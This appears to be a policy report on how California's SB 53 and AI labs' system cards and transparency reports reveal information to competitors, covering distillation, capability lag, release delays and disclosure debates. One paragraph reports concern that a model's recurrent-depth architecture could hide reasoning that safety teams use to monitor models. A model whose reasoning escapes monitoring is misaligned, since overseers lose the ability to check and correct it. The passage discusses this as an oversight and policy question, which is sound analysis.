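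Distillation might also explain why followers do worse at hacking. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, performed far below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. A follower can copy only what the leading model will answer, and companies such as OpenAI reserve their most advanced hacking features for vetted users. (CAISI took part in this July assessment although officials had told it in June to stop publishing, so the halt apparently left room for Chinese models.)

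The lag can't show how a follower caught up, since reading, distilling, hiring and independent work could all produce the same four months. It also can't show how long the follower will need to reach today's leaders. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, separates that question from how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level, which is what every figure in the table measures. UK AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag also excludes secret models, because Epoch AI compares only models with enough public test results.

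### What companies announce anyway

Developers tell customers a great deal that no law requires them to disclose. In one week of September, OpenAI described Astra as "moving into the AGI era" and Anthropic claimed to have the most advanced models for coding and knowledge work (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect 'em all?*). OpenAI also advertised Astra's perfect score for known flaws on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits.

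Information aimed at investors and recruits is often better evidence of a lab's direction than published capability results. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since it released Claude Code, its programming agent, in May 2025. Rivals can conclude from that growth, without any test score, that programming agents are worth building. Cloutier and colleagues also argue that, before o1 appeared, OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown and a paper on rewarding the steps in a model's reasoning both pointed towards reasoning models.

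SB 53 adds most to what rivals can learn when a company would prefer not to publish a result. For example, a large developer has to summarise an assessment that found its model had come close to helping someone make a nerve agent. The law also gives rivals more reason to trust a company's statements about catastrophic risk than its marketing, because a false statement about that risk could cost the company $1 million.

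The reporting duty does not cover all rival models. Epoch AI estimates that three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each took between 4×10^24 and 6×10^24 operations to train, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Their developers can read American companies' reports without having to publish any for those models. But they do publish the models' weights, which are far more useful to a competitor than a report, and Ho points out that richer laboratories can copy open models too.

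### Shorter system cards and delayed releases

The legal risk of volunteering detail could make system cards shorter, but there is little evidence that this has happened. After reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" in *GPT 5.5*. But all three cards appeared in April 2026 under the same law, so the law can't easily explain the difference, and thezvi attributes it to the companies' long-standing habits. A better test would compare each company's cards from before and after January 2026.

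Cards can also become less informative when models score too high for the tests to measure further gains. In the review of Opus 5, thezvi complains that the model had saturated Anthropic's autonomy tests and that the company was relying on impressions instead. The November lawsuits, which quote companies' own warnings against them, may do more to shorten cards than SB 53 does, but it is too early to tell.

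A company might also hold a model back to avoid reporting on it. Anthropic, however, published a long system card for Mythos Preview even though it kept the model from the general public because of its hacking ability. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, reviews the card in detail. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release by several weeks to build protections, but still announced that the model had crossed its highest threshold.

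Delays between training and release were common before the law. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in 2023. If Mythos finished training when they assume it did, Anthropic released Fable, the related public model, 114 days later. These cases give no sign that the law has lengthened the delay, though two cases are too few to show a trend and one of the dates is a guess.

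Preventing rivals from distilling a model is a stronger motive for withholding it than avoiding a required report. A frontier model earns far more than the report costs to write, so the requirement would matter only if the report had to reveal something customers could not learn by using the model. Current law requires little disclosure of that kind.

### Whether developers should publish more

People who study system cards mostly want comparable results. thezvi would like every laboratory to run every test that any of them runs. Campsie and colleagues note that even when companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Common tests would reveal little that is now secret, because the companies already publish many of these scores, though the tests could embarrass companies that did badly.

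Deciding what to disclose is harder for architecture. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, was among those who criticised Astra's reported use of recurrent depth, because it could hide some of the reasoning that developers and safety teams partly rely on to monitor models. Outsiders who want to judge a model's safety need to know how much of its reasoning remains readable. A developer could disclose that without revealing what it gained by hiding the rest, which is what rivals would like to know. A testing institute with access to the model could check the developer's claim.

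The industry disagrees on how far the law should go. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it. OpenAI's proposed amendment on monitoring would not require companies to publish more test results. Google's complaint about trade secrets has some merit when it comes to publishing architecture or training choices, but much less for publishing scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, which help a rival mainly by confirming that something is possible.

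### What rivals learn about model B

On 1 October 2027 the hypothetical company publishes its transparency report on the weaker copy of model B. Rivals may read in it that the copy is below the company's threshold for AI research, and some will wrongly conclude that nobody has automated AI research yet. They can learn more by buying access to the copy. Ho infers from the speed of OpenAI's smaller models that they have several times fewer parameters than the originals, and a careful rival could use the same approach to guess that the copy comes from an unusually large model.

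Suppose instead that the law had made the company announce on 1 April, when B started work, that B was doing most of its research. A rival that already knew how to train such a model, but had doubted it would work, might have one by July. A rival that had to work out the method from an outline might need seven months, as AlphaFold 2's imitators did, and have a weaker model in November. The announcement would therefore hurt the company most if its closest competitors knew the method and only doubted that it would work. Competitors already training a similar model in April would finish at about the same time either way.
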